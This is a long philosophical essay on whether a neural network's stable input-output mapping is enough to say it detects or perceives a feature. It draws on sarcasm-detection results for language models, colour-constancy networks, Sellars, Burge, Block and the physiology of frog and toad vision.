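# Behavioural Criteria for Attributing Perception or Feature Detection to Neural Networks

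## What a stable-response criterion says

A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units that learns its behaviour from examples. People who build and study these networks commonly say that one "sees" a horse, "detects" a curve or "recognises" a face. A behavioural criterion is a rule for deciding whether such a statement is true by varying the network's inputs and recording its outputs. The simplest is the stable-response criterion: a system detects a feature if, and only if, its responses map stably onto the presence or absence of that feature in its inputs. No canonical text states this criterion, but there are similar criteria in the philosophy of information, and people often seem to assume it when they talk about machine learning.

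A language model is a neural network that produces text in reply to a prompt, which usually contains both an instruction and the material to work on. To test whether such models detect sarcasm, Gole and Miranskyy (2025), in *Assessing how hyperparameters impact Large Language Models' sarcasm detection performance*, gave comment threads from Reddit's politics forum to a range of OpenAI and Meta models, with an instruction to classify the last reply as sarcastic "with yes or no". Half of the replies were sarcastic. One model, Llama-2-13b-chat, classified 51% of all the replies correctly, about the same as chance, but scored 0.67 on F1, which combines the share of sarcastic replies a model catches with the share of its yes answers that are correct. A program that always printed "yes" would get 50% right and also score 0.67 on F1. So the model very probably answered yes to nearly all the replies,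 sincere as well as sarcastic, which few people would call detecting sarcasm.

What was missing was a difference between its answers to the two kinds of reply, and the formal version of the criterion measures that difference. Write F for "the input has the feature", R for some response of the system, and C for the conditions, meaning everything that stays fixed while the inputs vary. Relative to C and to a contrast class, the range of inputs that lack the feature, a system detects F if and only if there is a response R for which

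P(R | F, C) − P(R | not-F, C) ≥ δ.

The first term is the hit rate and the second is the false-alarm rate. The threshold δ is above 0 and at most 1, and whoever makes the attribution has to choose it. When half of the inputs have the feature and the system answers only yes or no, the difference equals twice the accuracy minus one. Llama-2-13b-chat therefore scores about 0.02. GPT-4-0613, the best of the models that Gole and Miranskyy tested without special training, was right 70% of the time and scores 0.40. A version of Llama-2-13b reached 83.5% accuracy, or a score of 0.67, after fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the weights (the strengths of the connections) of an already trained model. Only the fine-tuned model counts as detecting sarcasm if δ is 0.5, but GPT-4-0613 also does if δ is 0.3. All of these models date from 2023, and the figures don't show how well current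 models perform.

In the formula, "some response R" can be an answer, a class label or the probability that the model assigns to a particular next word. The formula tests whether a system separates two kinds of input, not whether it labels them correctly, so a model that reliably printed "no" for sarcasm and "yes" for sincerity would pass, with "no" as its R. A researcher has to fix R in advance, since a search through thousands of candidate responses will turn up one that passes by luck. The method of reading off the response can also make a mapping look unstable. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) compares seven language models under twelve prompt templates and traces much of their apparent instability to rigid scoring, which missed correct answers in unexpected wording.

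Whether a model meets the criterion can depend entirely on the choice of contrast class. In *When Models Hear What They Expect*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested two Qwen Omni models, which take sound as well as text. They selected sincere English utterances that the models had classified correctly, raised the pitch by 8.8% and lengthened the existing pauses by about half. With their weights unchanged, the models then classified between 34% and 61% of these utterances as sarcastic, depending on the model and the form of the audio, although sarcastic speech in the English recordings tended towards lower pitch. If utterances like these made up the contrast class, a model with a perfect hit rate would have a difference between hit rate and false-alarm rate of 0.66 at best and 0.39 at worst.

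The same experiments show why the criterion should use the difference between hit rate and false-alarm rate rather than a summary score such as F1. When Chen and colleagues added the full voice recording to an English transcript, the larger model's false alarms rose by 9.8% of all samples and its misses fell by 7.5%. Half of the samples were sincere, so the false-alarm rate rose by roughly 20 points and the hit rate by roughly 15. The difference therefore shrank by about 5 points, even though the average F1 rose. In signal detection terms, most of this change is a stronger bias toward answering yes.

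### The two directions of the mapping

The formula uses the probability of a response given an input, such as how often the model answers yes when a comment is sarcastic. Someone who sees a yes usually wants to know the reverse, P(F | R), which is the probability that the comment is sarcastic given that answer. These probabilities can be very different. Suppose a model has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and 1% of comments are sarcastic. Out of 10,000 comments, 100 are sarcastic, and the model flags 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 sincere ones. Only 90 of its 585 yes answers are correct, so P(F | R) is about 15%. Yet the difference in the formula is 0.85, so the model meets the criterion for almost any choice of δ.

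| Share of comments that are sarcastic | Hit rate minus false-alarm rate | P(F given R) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.85 | 95% |
| 12% | 0.85 | 71% |
| 1% | 0.85 | 15% |
| 0.25% | 0.85 | 4% |

Low rates of sarcasm are realistic. *A Large Self-Annotated Corpus for Sarcasm* (Khodak, Saunshi and Vodrahalli, 2017) covers 533 million Reddit comments, of which 0.25% were marked as sarcastic by the people who wrote them. A hand check of 500 unmarked comments suggested that about 2% of unmarked comments were also sarcastic. In a corpus of internet arguments, the share was 12%. Most test sets, including the one Gole and Miranskyy used, are balanced at 50%, where the two directions look deceptively similar.

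Philosophers who write about natural information, the sense in which smoke carries the information that there is a fire, have mostly asked how probable a condition in the world is given the response. Stegmann's *Prospects for probabilistic theories of natural information* reviews the main proposals. Fred Dretske held in 1981 that smoke carries this information only if the probability of fire, given the smoke, is one. Critics found that too strong, because hardly any sign is perfect. Nicholas Shea, and Andrea Scarantino and Gualtiero Piccinini, require only that the condition be more probable with the sign than without it. In the invented model, the probability that a comment is sarcastic is 15% after a yes and about 0.1% after a no, so the model fails Dretske's test badly but passes the weaker one.

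That agreement between the weaker test and the formula is no accident. As long as none of the probabilities involved is 0 or 1,

P(F) · P(not-F) · [P(R | F) − P(R | not-F)] = P(R) · P(not-R) · [P(F | R) − P(F | not-R)],

so if the difference is positive in one direction it is positive in the other. The sizes need not match: here they are 0.85 and 0.15. The reason for stating the criterion from input to response is that P(F | R) falls when sarcasm becomes rarer, even if nothing about the system or about the sarcasm has changed. It would be odd for a model to lose its ability to detect sarcasm because people had become more sincere.

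Some related philosophical accounts include a condition that the formula lacks. Shea requires the correlation to hold for a "common natural reason". Robert Cummins's definition, quoted in the online overview *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, requires a system to produce a state "when, only when, and because of" the thing represented. The formula covers "when" and "only when" in a graded form but leaves out "because of", so a model that reacts to something that merely accompanies sarcasm can satisfy it.

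### Three kinds of stability

The word "stably" has to cover repetitions, inputs and conditions. Repetition matters because language models usually pick each next word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a yes on one run and a no on the next. *Who Sees the Risk?* (2025) gives the example of a doctor, who could not rely on a diagnostic model whose results changed from run to run. Stability across inputs matters because sarcasm comes in many wordings and dialects. One survey, *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025), cites a benchmark on which sarcasm detection carried over poorly from varieties of English spoken mostly by native speakers to varieties spoken mainly as a second language.

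A hit rate of 90% could mean that the model answers yes nine times in ten to every sarcastic comment, or that it always answers yes to nine-tenths of them and never to the rest, which might be all those written in Indian English. The formula gives both models the same number, so the difference alone doesn't show whether a model consistently misses some kinds of sarcastic comment.

The formula mentions only one C, so it does not address stability across conditions. A correlation can be strong where it holds without holding widely. In Stegmann's example, footprints of a certain shape might raise the probability that quail live in a forest by 94%, but if the forest also held many pheasants with indistinguishable feet, the same prints would raise it by only 54%. For language models, the obvious condition to vary is the wording of the prompt. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation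 of LLMs* (2025) reports that models gave one consistent answer across paraphrases for about 70% to 85% of benchmark questions, and two or more different answers for the rest.

A stable-response criterion must specify the conditions under which the mapping has to hold. Three quantifiers over these conditions are possible, and they give different results for the same model. Suppose δ is 0.5, two prompts are admissible, and the difference is 0.7 under prompt A and 0.1 under prompt B.

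| The inequality must hold | Verdict on the model |
|---|---|
| in these conditions | detects sarcasm under A, does not under B |
| in all admissible conditions | does not detect sarcasm |
| in some admissible condition | detects sarcasm |

On the first reading, detection belongs to the model together with its prompt. A single experiment can settle whether it occurs, but "this model detects sarcasm" is incomplete until the prompt is specified. On the second reading, a model detects a feature only if it does so under every admissible prompt. One counterexample refutes such a claim, and no finite number of prompts can prove it when the admissible set is open-ended. This standard may also be very demanding in practice. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) cites a benchmark on which even strong models did much worse under their worst prompts, which were often hard to predict.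 On the third reading, a model detects a feature if it can do so when asked in the right way. One success is enough to establish this, but no number of failures can quite refute it.

Evaluators already make this choice in other terms. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026) describes proposals to test a model on many prompts and report its maximum score, its average or a combination. The maximum corresponds to "some". The average corresponds to none of the three, and a model can have a good average while failing completely on a few prompts.

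R must be free to change with C. If one prompt asks for "yes" when a comment is sarcastic and another asks for "no", requiring the same R for both would penalise a model for following instructions. The second and third readings also depend mostly on what counts as "admissible". If a prompt may contain a list of the sarcastic comments, any model that can look things up satisfies the third reading. If the weights may change as well, so does nearly any network that somebody could train for the task. Conditional analyses of capabilities try to handle this difficulty.

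The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* discusses the same problem for the proposal that a mental state means whatever causes it under normal conditions. Jerry Fodor objects that even if a brain state means "dog" in good light, foxes also cause it in bad light, so it could equally be said to mean "dog or fox" there. Something other than these correlations must determine which conditions count as normal. A researcher who chooses the admissible prompts after seeing where the model succeeds has the same problem, but the choice of prompts hides it.

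### Why judge by behaviour

Much of the appeal of a behavioural criterion is practical. Researchers can apply it without access to a system's internals, which matters when a company doesn't release a model's weights. Chen and colleagues could test Google's closed Gemini 3 Flash Preview on their altered recordings without changing their method, and between 5% and 17% of its correct answers on sincere utterances flipped to sarcastic. The same test also works on animals, people and machines. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (Wichmann and Geirhos, 2023) reviews many studies comparing how people and networks recognise objects, including whether they make mistakes on the same images. And once researchers have fixed F, R, C, δ and the contrast class, the claim can turn out false, unlike most claims that machines "understand".

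The obvious objection is that a match between inputs and outputs leaves open how the system produces it. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, accept that many different algorithms can perform the same task, but argue that the contrast between behaviour and mechanism is easy to overdraw, because well-chosen edge cases and patterns of breakdown help to narrow down the candidates. The stretched pauses, for example, revealed a good deal about what the models were responding to, none of which would have shown up in a plain accuracy score.

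### Parts of networks, and two uses of "feature"

The criterion applies to parts of a network as well as to the whole. For each input, a unit produces a number called its activation, and R can be "this unit's activation is above 2". If the activation is above 2 for curves and seldom for anything else, the unit meets the criterion for detecting curves. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reviews how several sciences talk about representation, and this criterion is close to the most permissive notion it distinguishes. On that notion, an internal state represents whatever it statistically depends on, so a person's heart rate represents how excited they are.

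Researchers often look for such dependence with a probe, a small classifier that they train on a network's activations to predict a feature. A successful probe shows that the activations hold the information in a form that a simple classifier can extract. As Baker and colleagues stress, it cannot show that the network uses the information, and such use is one of Harding's criteria for representation. Probes also pose a problem for the stable-response criterion because their output comes from something the researcher has added, so whether it can serve as the network's R is open to dispute.

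The word "feature" is also ambiguous in discussions of a network's parts. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples from two influential papers on the inner workings of networks. Olah and colleagues mostly use the word for things inside the network, connected to one another by weights, while Elhage and colleagues mostly use it for properties of the input, such as the colour red or a dog's snout. Both papers occasionally use it in the other sense. Philosophers distinguish the two as a representation's vehicle, the internal thing that does the representing, and its content, which is what it represents.

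It is safest to keep "feature" for the property of the input, and to call the part of the network a unit, a direction (a particular pattern across the activations of many units) or, where researchers have extracted it by further training, a learned feature. The wording matters because the criterion is a claim about how the two are related. Once a unit is called "the curve feature", it sounds true by definition that it detects curves, even though the hit rate and the false-alarm rate are meant to test this.

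## The parrot that says "red": is a reliable response enough for perception?

Robert Brandom, in *The Centrality of Sellars' Two-Ply Account of Observation*, imagines a parrot that has learned to make the noise "That's red" whenever it can see something red. Suppose a human observer would say the same words in exactly the same circumstances. If R is the noise and F is the presence of something red, the parrot and the person have the same hit rate and the same false-alarm rate, so the stable-response criterion gives the same result for both. Yet most people would say that the person has observed and reported a fact, and that the parrot has done something less. Philosophers disagree about what the parrot lacks. Their answers matter directly for image classifiers, networks that assign a label to each picture, because a classifier that prints "red" seems much like the parrot.

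### Responding and reporting

The parrot and the person share what Brandom calls a reliable differential responsive disposition, a dependable tendency to respond to some kinds of stimulus differently from others. Iron has such a disposition too. It rusts in some surroundings and not in others, so in a thin sense it sorts them into two kinds. Thermostats and land mines are further examples. Brandom thinks that knowing anything by observation requires these dispositions, but that they fall far short of knowledge.

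Brandom finds the missing part in Wilfrid Sellars's essay "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind" (1956), which he reads as resting on a "two-ply" account of observation, though he admits that Sellars never makes this idea as explicit as a reader would like. One ply is the responsive disposition, and the other is the ability to take part in the practice of giving and asking for reasons. A person who says "That's red" has made a claim that she can use as a premise and that other people can ask her to justify. She treats it as following from "That's scarlet", as implying that the thing has a colour, and as incompatible with its being green. The parrot does none of this. A listener may conclude from its noise that something red is nearby, just as she could from an instrument reading.

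Making a claim also means committing oneself to it, which the parrot does not do. Sellars tells a story in which this commitment is separate from the disposition to respond. John works in a tie shop and has learned to tell green ties from blue ones in daylight. The shop then installs electric lights, under which some blue ties prompt him to say "green". After he and others have checked the ties outside, John stops saying "It's green" under the lights and says "It looks green". On Brandom's reading, John is still disposed to call the tie green but withholds his endorsement of that claim.

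The two-ply account doesn't appeal to a private experience that the person has and the parrot lacks. Brandom describes grasping a concept as the practical ability to tell what follows from a claim and what would count against it. An examiner could test much of that ability from outside, for example by asking the parrot whether the red thing is coloured. So the account allows for judging by behaviour, but it implies that one response matched to one feature is not enough. Commitment is harder to test, because someone who makes a claim becomes answerable for it, and a record of outputs doesn't settle whether that has happened.

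A thermostat that switches the heating on below 19 degrees has only the disposition to respond reliably. If it had a second switch that closed below 25 degrees, both switches would be closed on a cold day. This would match the inference that anything below 19 degrees is also below 25, but the temperature would close each switch separately, and neither switch's state would serve as a reason for the other's.

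Image classifiers can give a similar false impression that they treat red and green as incompatible. A typical classifier gives every label a probability, and the probabilities add up to one, so when "red" goes up, the total for "green" and the other labels has to go down. The same happens with "red" and "scarlet" if both are on the list, although every scarlet thing is red. The exclusion comes from the output format, not from what the labels mean, so Brandom would presumably group the classifier with the parrot. A model that also produces language is a harder case for him. It will usually reply that scarlet things are red and that red things have a colour, and the question is then whether it commits itself to anything by saying so.

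### The same colour in a different light

Sellars's standard for observation excludes parrots, and presumably babies and nearly all other animals. Tyler Burge proposed a much less intellectual standard for perception in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010). As Adams and Maher explain in *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*, Burge holds that a sensory state is a perception if and only if a perceptual constancy mechanism produces it. Such a mechanism responds the same way to a property of an object (the distal property) even when the stimulation of the sense organs (the proximal stimulation) varies. The process is automatic and unconscious, and requires no reasoning.

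Surface colour is a good example. The light that reaches the eye from a surface depends on the light falling on the surface and the fraction it reflects. In a simplified spectrum of three bands (long, medium and short wavelengths), neutral daylight might have a strength of 100 in each band, and yellowish evening light might have strengths of 120, 100 and 60. A grey card reflects half the light in every band, while a tan card reflects 60%, 50% and 30%, in the same order. Both hang on a white wall that reflects 90% of the light in every band.

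| What the eye receives | Long | Medium | Short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey card, evening light | 60 | 50 | 30 |
| Tan card, neutral light | 60 | 50 | 30 |
| White wall, evening light | 108 | 90 | 54 |
| White wall, neutral light | 90 | 90 | 90 |

The two cards send exactly the same light to the eye, so a system can tell them apart only by also using the light from the wall. In the evening, dividing the card's values by the wall's gives 0.56 in all three bands, which is right for a grey card. In neutral light, it gives 0.67, 0.56 and 0.33, which is right for a tan one.

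This division works only if the wall is white. Burge's "formation principles" are the regular processes by which a perceptual system favours likely causes of a stimulus over unlikely ones. The perceiver doesn't consult them as rules. Suppose the wall is yellow and, in neutral light, sends 90, 75 and 45 to the eye. Dividing the tan card's values by these gives 0.67 in every band, so the system represents the card as grey. For Burge, this is a misrepresentation, because the state is about the card's colour and gets it wrong. Burge and Burge (2022), in *Shape, Perspective, & What Is and Is Not Perceived*, report that nearly everyone in perceptual psychology, philosophy and art now agrees that people perceive objects and their properties, not the images those objects cast.

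Constancy is closely related to the stable-response criterion. Jonathan Cohen's article *Perceptual Constancy* gives the textbook definition as stability in perceptual response, and Adams and Maher quote the rest of it, "across a range of varying perceptual conditions". In the formula, F has to be a property of the object, and the inputs have to include that object in many kinds of light. A researcher can test this without looking inside the network. But Burge also requires that a perceptual state have a biologically evolved function of indicating something in the environment. A network did not evolve biologically, so it fails Burge's test unless training can take the place of evolution.

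### Colour constancy in deep networks

In *Deep neural models for color classification and color constancy*, Flachot, Akbarinia and colleagues (2022) tested whether networks can learn colour constancy. They rendered pictures of an object floating in a simple room with six coloured patches on the back wall. The object had one of 2,115 shapes and one of 1,600 surface colours from the Munsell system, a standard set of colour samples. The network had to pick the sample that matched the object's surface. One set of pictures used 279 natural lights, and the other used only D65, a standard form of daylight. The spread of the natural lights was larger than the typical distance between neighbouring samples, so a network that ignored the light would often choose wrongly.

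The researchers trained ten copies of a small network on each set. They called the group trained on many lights DeepCC and the group trained on one light Deep65. On new pictures of the kind each had trained on, Deep65 was right 86% of the time and DeepCC 76%, while guessing would be right 0.06% of the time. With so many labels, the average false-alarm rate is close to zero, so the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate is about 0.86 for Deep65 and 0.76 for DeepCC. Both networks easily meet the stable-response criterion.

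Flachot and colleagues then tested both groups under four lights that were not used in training. They scored the answers with a constancy index, which is one minus the ratio of the error to the colour shift that the light causes. A network that compensates fully scores 1, and one whose error is as large as the shift scores 0.

| Network and scene, under four new lights | Median share correct | Median constancy index |
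|---|---|---|
| Deep65, normal scene | 0% | mostly negative |
| DeepCC, normal scene | 80% | 1 |
| DeepCC, wall patches removed | 40% | 0.62 |
| DeepCC, patches coloured as in daylight | 25% | 0.22 |
| DeepCC, whole room as in daylight | 0% | below 0 |

Deep65 scored better on familiar pictures but almost completely failed under new lights. The two groups had the same architecture, so a test under only one light would not reveal the difference between them.

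In the last condition, the researchers cut out an object lit by one of the new lights and placed it in a room lit by daylight, which is like moving the grey card from the evening scene onto the daylight wall. DeepCC's typical error was almost identical to Deep65's. Flachot and colleagues expect that people would fail too, because the picture no longer contains the information needed to answer correctly. The failure supports the claim that DeepCC has a constancy mechanism, because a system that uses the surroundings to identify colour should make this mistake. Four other networks, three of them much larger, hardly needed the patches, but they failed in the same way when the lighting of the whole room didn't match the object's.

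The networks were also doing more than removing an overall tint. Flachot and colleagues compared DeepCC with a method that was given the true colour of the light and corrected the whole picture for it, much like the division by the white wall. That method had a larger median error than DeepCC, probably because light bouncing off the walls makes the illumination uneven. People don't seem to depend on measuring the light. *Human-Aligned Evaluation of a Pixel-wise DNN Color Constancy Model* (2026) cites several studies in which observers judged the colour of the light poorly but still identified surface colours reliably. A network that can't report the colour of the light may still have human-like colour constancy.

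These results come from pictures of one simulated room, all from the same viewpoint. Flachot and colleagues call DeepCC's performance "supra-human" because its index was above 0.83, near the top of the range found in studies of people, in three-quarters of cases. But the people in those studies had not practised on hundreds of thousands of pictures of one room. DeepCC's constancy also varied with the light, averaging 0.86 under a yellowish light similar to those in training and 0.64 under a reddish one unlike any of them.

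Familiar objects make constancy harder to test. *Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), a study of models that take both pictures and text, illustrates colour constancy with a white wall that people still see as white when the light changes. Many walls are white, so a model could answer correctly from memory. People may also use memory, since they show better constancy for objects they know. In the simulated room, any shape could have any colour, so memory could not help.

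### Is constancy enough?

Adams and Maher argue that constancy alone doesn't make a state a representation. They compare constancy mechanisms with shivering, which Burge would count as a mere sensory response. Shivering has the function of indicating a drop in the body's core temperature, but an animal may shiver when no drop has occurred. So constancy mechanisms aren't the only ones that can err. The remaining difference is that shivering indicates something inside the body and colour constancy indicates something outside it, and Adams and Maher see no reason why that should matter so much.

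Burge's reason is that a constancy mechanism separates reality from appearance. Adams and Maher reply that the image on the retina is as real as the table that casts it, so a system that responds to one and not the other has only told two real things apart. They add that a sphere casts the same outline from every side, yet it would be strange if people perceived cubes but not spheres. They admit that this example isn't decisive, and it seems weak because the sphere's image still changes size with distance.

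Adams and Maher's other objection is that constancy mechanisms can't correct themselves. Those for size, for instance, overestimate and underestimate in predictable ways and go on doing so. Adams and Maher argue that a state can be inaccurate in its own right only if the system it belongs to can change its behaviour when it gets things wrong. A window can't respond when someone says it should be shut, whereas a man can shut his mouth when he tells himself to. A larger system might be able to correct itself. Some disputed evidence suggests that adult vervet monkeys punish infants for giving alarm calls when there is no predator. John in the tie shop would meet Adams and Maher's requirement as well as Sellars's, but theirs doesn't demand language.

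Whether a network could satisfy it depends on what counts as part of the system. After training, a classifier with fixed weights makes the same mistake on the same picture every time. During training, a procedure compares each answer with the correct label and adjusts the weights, so the network and the procedure together do respond to errors. But the labels come from outside, and Brette, in *The machine learning analogy of perception*, lists this among the ways in which learning from labelled pictures differs from perceiving, since nobody gives an animal labels. He uses hearing as an example. A sound reaches one ear slightly before the other, and the delay changes in a regular way as the animal turns its head, so the relation between movement and delay can serve as the label for the sound's direction. A network could in principle learn this way too, so the objection applies to training with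 supplied labels and not to every way of training a network.

### A table with every answer in it

Adams and Maher, like Brandom, require more from a system than one reliable response, but much of what they require would be visible in a wider range of behaviour. Ned Block argues in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that no behaviour would be enough. He is writing about intelligence, and he rejects the view that a system is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

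Block asks the reader to imagine programmers who list every conversation that could be typed in an hour and in which one side's contributions make sense. The list is enormous but finite. Each time someone types a sentence, a machine searches the list for conversations that begin with the exchange so far, picks one at random and prints its next line. The machine will reply sensibly to anything, but Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because any cleverness in its replies belongs to the programmers. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

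The argument also applies to the senses. An intelligent being could have eyes that deliver grids of black and white dots. Only finitely many such pictures are possible, so programmers could in principle list the right reaction to each sequence of them. A simpler version, for recognition, is a table of every possible dot picture of a certain size, each labelled by a careful person. For any feature that such pictures can show, the table's hit rate minus its false-alarm rate is as high as the labeller's accuracy allows.

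Block doesn't discuss whether such a table would perceive anything, but his verdict seems to apply to perception too, since only the labeller ever looked at a horse. It applies much less well to detection. A thermostat is little more than a table with two rows, one for cold and one for warm, and few people would deny that it detects cold.

Block concludes only that at least one kind of internal process rules intelligence out, so his argument allows for intelligent systems that work differently from people. He imagines Martians who act like humans but process information differently, and he thinks it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. He also accepts that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems could have an intelligence of its own. DeepCC's correct answers about shapes and lights that were absent from its training can't be stored replies, so Block's complaint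 about the table doesn't apply to them. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, rejects his argument altogether and attributes the table machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour rather than to its internal processes, which Block blames.

### Behaviour as evidence

Palminteri and Wu (2026), in *Beyond computational equivalence*, defend the use of behaviour against Block on different grounds. Their paper is about consciousness in machines, but their reply applies to attributing mental processes in general. They argue that no physical machine could store all those conversations, and that even if one could, finding the right reply would take far too long. A scientist who gets prompt and sensible answers to almost any question can therefore conclude that something other than a list is producing them. The number of possible pictures supports this argument. A 128 by 128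 grid, the resolution of DeepCC's pictures, allows about 10 to the power of 4,932 different black-and-white pictures, while the observable universe contains roughly 10 to the power of 80 atoms.

This doesn't refute Block, who only needs his machine to be possible in principle, because he is attacking a definition. Palminteri and Wu don't offer a definition. Their "behavioral inference principle" is that a scientist should attribute a mental process to a system when doing so helps to explain and predict its behaviour. They express it with Bayes' rule, in which C is the process and B the observed behaviour:

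P(C | B) = P(B | C) · P(C) / P(B).

The prior, P(C), depends on everything else we know about the system. When C is consciousness, the prior is practically 1 for other people and low for language models, because they are physically so unlike anything known to be conscious. P(B) is the probability of the behaviour from any cause. A model that has learned from human writing will tend to talk as conscious people do whether or not it is conscious, so such talk is weak evidence. Palminteri and Wu think current language models are very likely not conscious.

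The same reasoning extends to perception, although they don't apply it there. Suppose the prior probability that a network compensates for the colour of the light is 10%. If a test uses one light, and 90% of networks pass it whether or not they compensate, a pass leaves the probability at 10%. If the test uses new lights, and 90% of the networks that compensate still pass but only 1% of the others do, a pass raises the probability to 91%. The principle needs an explicit hypothesis about the process in question, and researchers agree much less about the processes behind consciousness than about what compensating for the light requires. The principle may therefore work better for colour constancy than for consciousness, which it was designed for.

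This still does not defend the stable-response criterion as stated, because the criterion is an "if and only if" claim and Palminteri and Wu want to do without necessary and sufficient conditions. They treat a stable mapping as evidence of some further process, a conclusion that later evidence can overturn.

### Detection and perception

Supporters of the criterion can also say that it was meant only for detection. A system detects a feature when one of its states carries information about the feature and has the function of carrying it. Perception requires more, and the accounts above disagree about what. Burge asks for constancy, Adams and Maher for a system that can correct itself, and Sellars, whose subject is strictly observation, for a place in the practice of giving reasons. All of them can accept that many things detect features without perceiving them. William Ramsey doubts that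 a mere receptor represents anything, but detection in this sense doesn't have to be representation.

The formula is too permissive even as an account of detection. Iron rusts in damp air and hardly at all in dry air, so rust as R and damp as F can meet any reasonable threshold. But the rust isn't there to carry information about damp, and nothing uses it for that. By contrast, many thermostats contain a metal strip that bends as the temperature changes, and the maker put it there because its bending can work the switch. Natural selection can give a state in an animal this kind of role. In a network, the role could most obviously come from training and from how later parts of the network use the state. Determining which property the state serves to indicate is a separate problem, and the standard example is a frog snapping at flies.

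Deep65 and DeepCC show how far apart the verdicts on a classifier can be.

| Standard | Deep65 | DeepCC |
|---|---|---|
| Detection of surface colour | yes, in standard daylight | yes, in many lights |
| Inference from behaviour, after Palminteri and Wu | no reason to think it compensates for the light | good reason to think so |
| Burge | no perception | constancy, and perception if training can replace evolution |
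| Adams and Maher | no perception | none, unless the training procedure is part of the system |
| Brandom | no observation | no observation |

Adding more lights wouldn't change Brandom's verdict, because it would only make the disposition more reliable, but Burge's verdict depends heavily on the lights. A high score on ordinary photographs supports the claim that a classifier detects something in photographs of that kind. It doesn't yet support the claim that the classifier sees the colour of a surface, because it doesn't show which of the two networks the classifier resembles.

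## The frog that snaps at flies: which feature does a response detect?

Unlike a thermostat, an animal has no maker who could say what its responses are for. The things that trigger a response may also have several properties that nearly always occur together. Philosophers' usual example is a frog that snaps at flies. Flies are food, and they are also small, dark and moving. The frog's response maps onto all of these properties, so the stable-response criterion counts it as detecting each one. Whether the frog makes a mistake when it snaps at a lead pellet depends on which property its response is about.

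### Recordings from the frog's eye

*What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues, 1959) starts from how frogs feed. A frog will starve surrounded by food that doesn't move, but it will leap at anything the size of an insect or worm that moves like one, including a dangled piece of meat.

Earlier researchers had mostly tested the frog's retina with small spots of light. Lettvin and colleagues instead put the frog's eye at the centre of a grey aluminium hemisphere and used magnets to move objects across its inner surface. They used a fine electrode to record the pulses in single fibres of the optic nerve, which runs from the eye to the brain, and found four main types of fibre. One type responded to sharp edges, another to moving edges and a third to dimming. The fourth type, which they called convexity detectors, became famous.

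A convexity detector responded when a dark object up to about three degrees wide, or 5 cm at a distance of a metre, entered its part of the visual field. It did not respond to long straight edges. A dark square slightly wider than the detector's field had no effect when it entered side first, but a strong effect when it entered corner first. Making the light 300 times dimmer changed the response little. When the researchers waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass in front of the frog's eye, the detector did not fire. It fired strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across the picture, but stopped when they fixed the object to the picture and moved both together.

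Lettvin and colleagues were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers". They explain in their summary that they arrived at such names by looking for the stimulus that excited a fibre most, and then for the aspect of it that mattered, meaning that changes in everything else made little difference. This is close to applying the stable-response criterion to part of a nervous system. It supports a description such as "small dark object moving against its background", but "bug" adds an interpretation. The frogs lay still under a damp cloth throughout, so the recordings don't show that these fibres make a frog snap.

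### Toads and moving bars

Ewert (1974), in *The Neural Basis of Visually Guided Behavior*, compared recordings like these with behaviour. He used toads rather than frogs because toads repeat the same reactions for a long time and are hard to condition, while frogs' motivation changes quickly. The toad sat in a glass cylinder while a piece of black cardboard circled it 7 cm away against a white background. Ewert counted how many times a minute the toad turned towards the cardboard. He then moved the same cardboard shapes past the eye while recording from the retinal cells whose fibres form the optic nerve.

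| Change to a small square | Toad's turning | Firing of retinal cells |
|---|---|---|
| Longer in the direction of movement | rises, then levels off | hardly changes |
| Longer across the direction of movement | falls | about the same as for a square of that height |
| Larger on all sides | peaks at 4 to 8 degrees; above 30 degrees the toad turns away | peaks at a size that depends on the type of cell |

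A toad treats a strip like a worm when the strip moves lengthwise, but mostly ignores it when it moves upright. The toad's retinal cells don't make this distinction, so Ewert concluded that its retina contains no worm detectors. This is also a reason to be careful with the name "bug perceivers", although the comparison between toads and frogs is imperfect. In *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads*, a later summary of his work, Ewert reports that common toads distinguish the two kinds of movement most sharply and water frogs least.

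Certain cells in the tectum, the part of the midbrain where most optic fibres end, do distinguish a wormlike strip from an upright one. In freely moving toads, these cells fired strongly just before the animal turned towards a wormlike strip. When the strip moved upright, they produced one or two pulses and the toad stayed still. Ewert also removed a neighbouring region, including part of the thalamus, that normally inhibits the tectum. The toads then turned towards every moving object, and the cells responded to upright bars as well. The cells and the behaviour lost their selectivity together, which is much better evidence that the cells guide hunting than a correlation alone.

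Ewert thinks "worm detector" is a misleading name for these cells because they respond "preferably but not exclusively" to wormlike objects. He prefers "prey detector" because he takes their activity to measure how well a stimulus fits the category of prey, as defined by the toad's behaviour. But if prey means whatever toads treat as prey, then the black cardboard they hunt also counts as prey, and a toad can never be wrong about what is prey.

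### How error disappears

A frog snaps at flies, but also at pellets and bits of meat. In the wild, toads may approach leaves moving in the wind and objects floating on water as prey, according to Wang and Ewert's *Configurational pattern discrimination in toads*. If a response represents whatever reliably causes it, the frog's snap represents "fly or pellet or meat or leaf", and every snap is accurate. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Fodor's example of foxes that look like dogs in bad light has the same structure.

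The formula for the stable-response criterion cannot prevent this. If a response has false alarms for F, a researcher can define a new feature that includes both F and the things that caused the false alarms, and the response will usually fit it better. In the extreme case, the feature is "whatever makes this frog snap", for which the hit rate is 1 and the false-alarm rate is 0. Harding's criteria for representation include the possibility of error, and many philosophers agree that a state that could never be wrong wouldn't represent anything.

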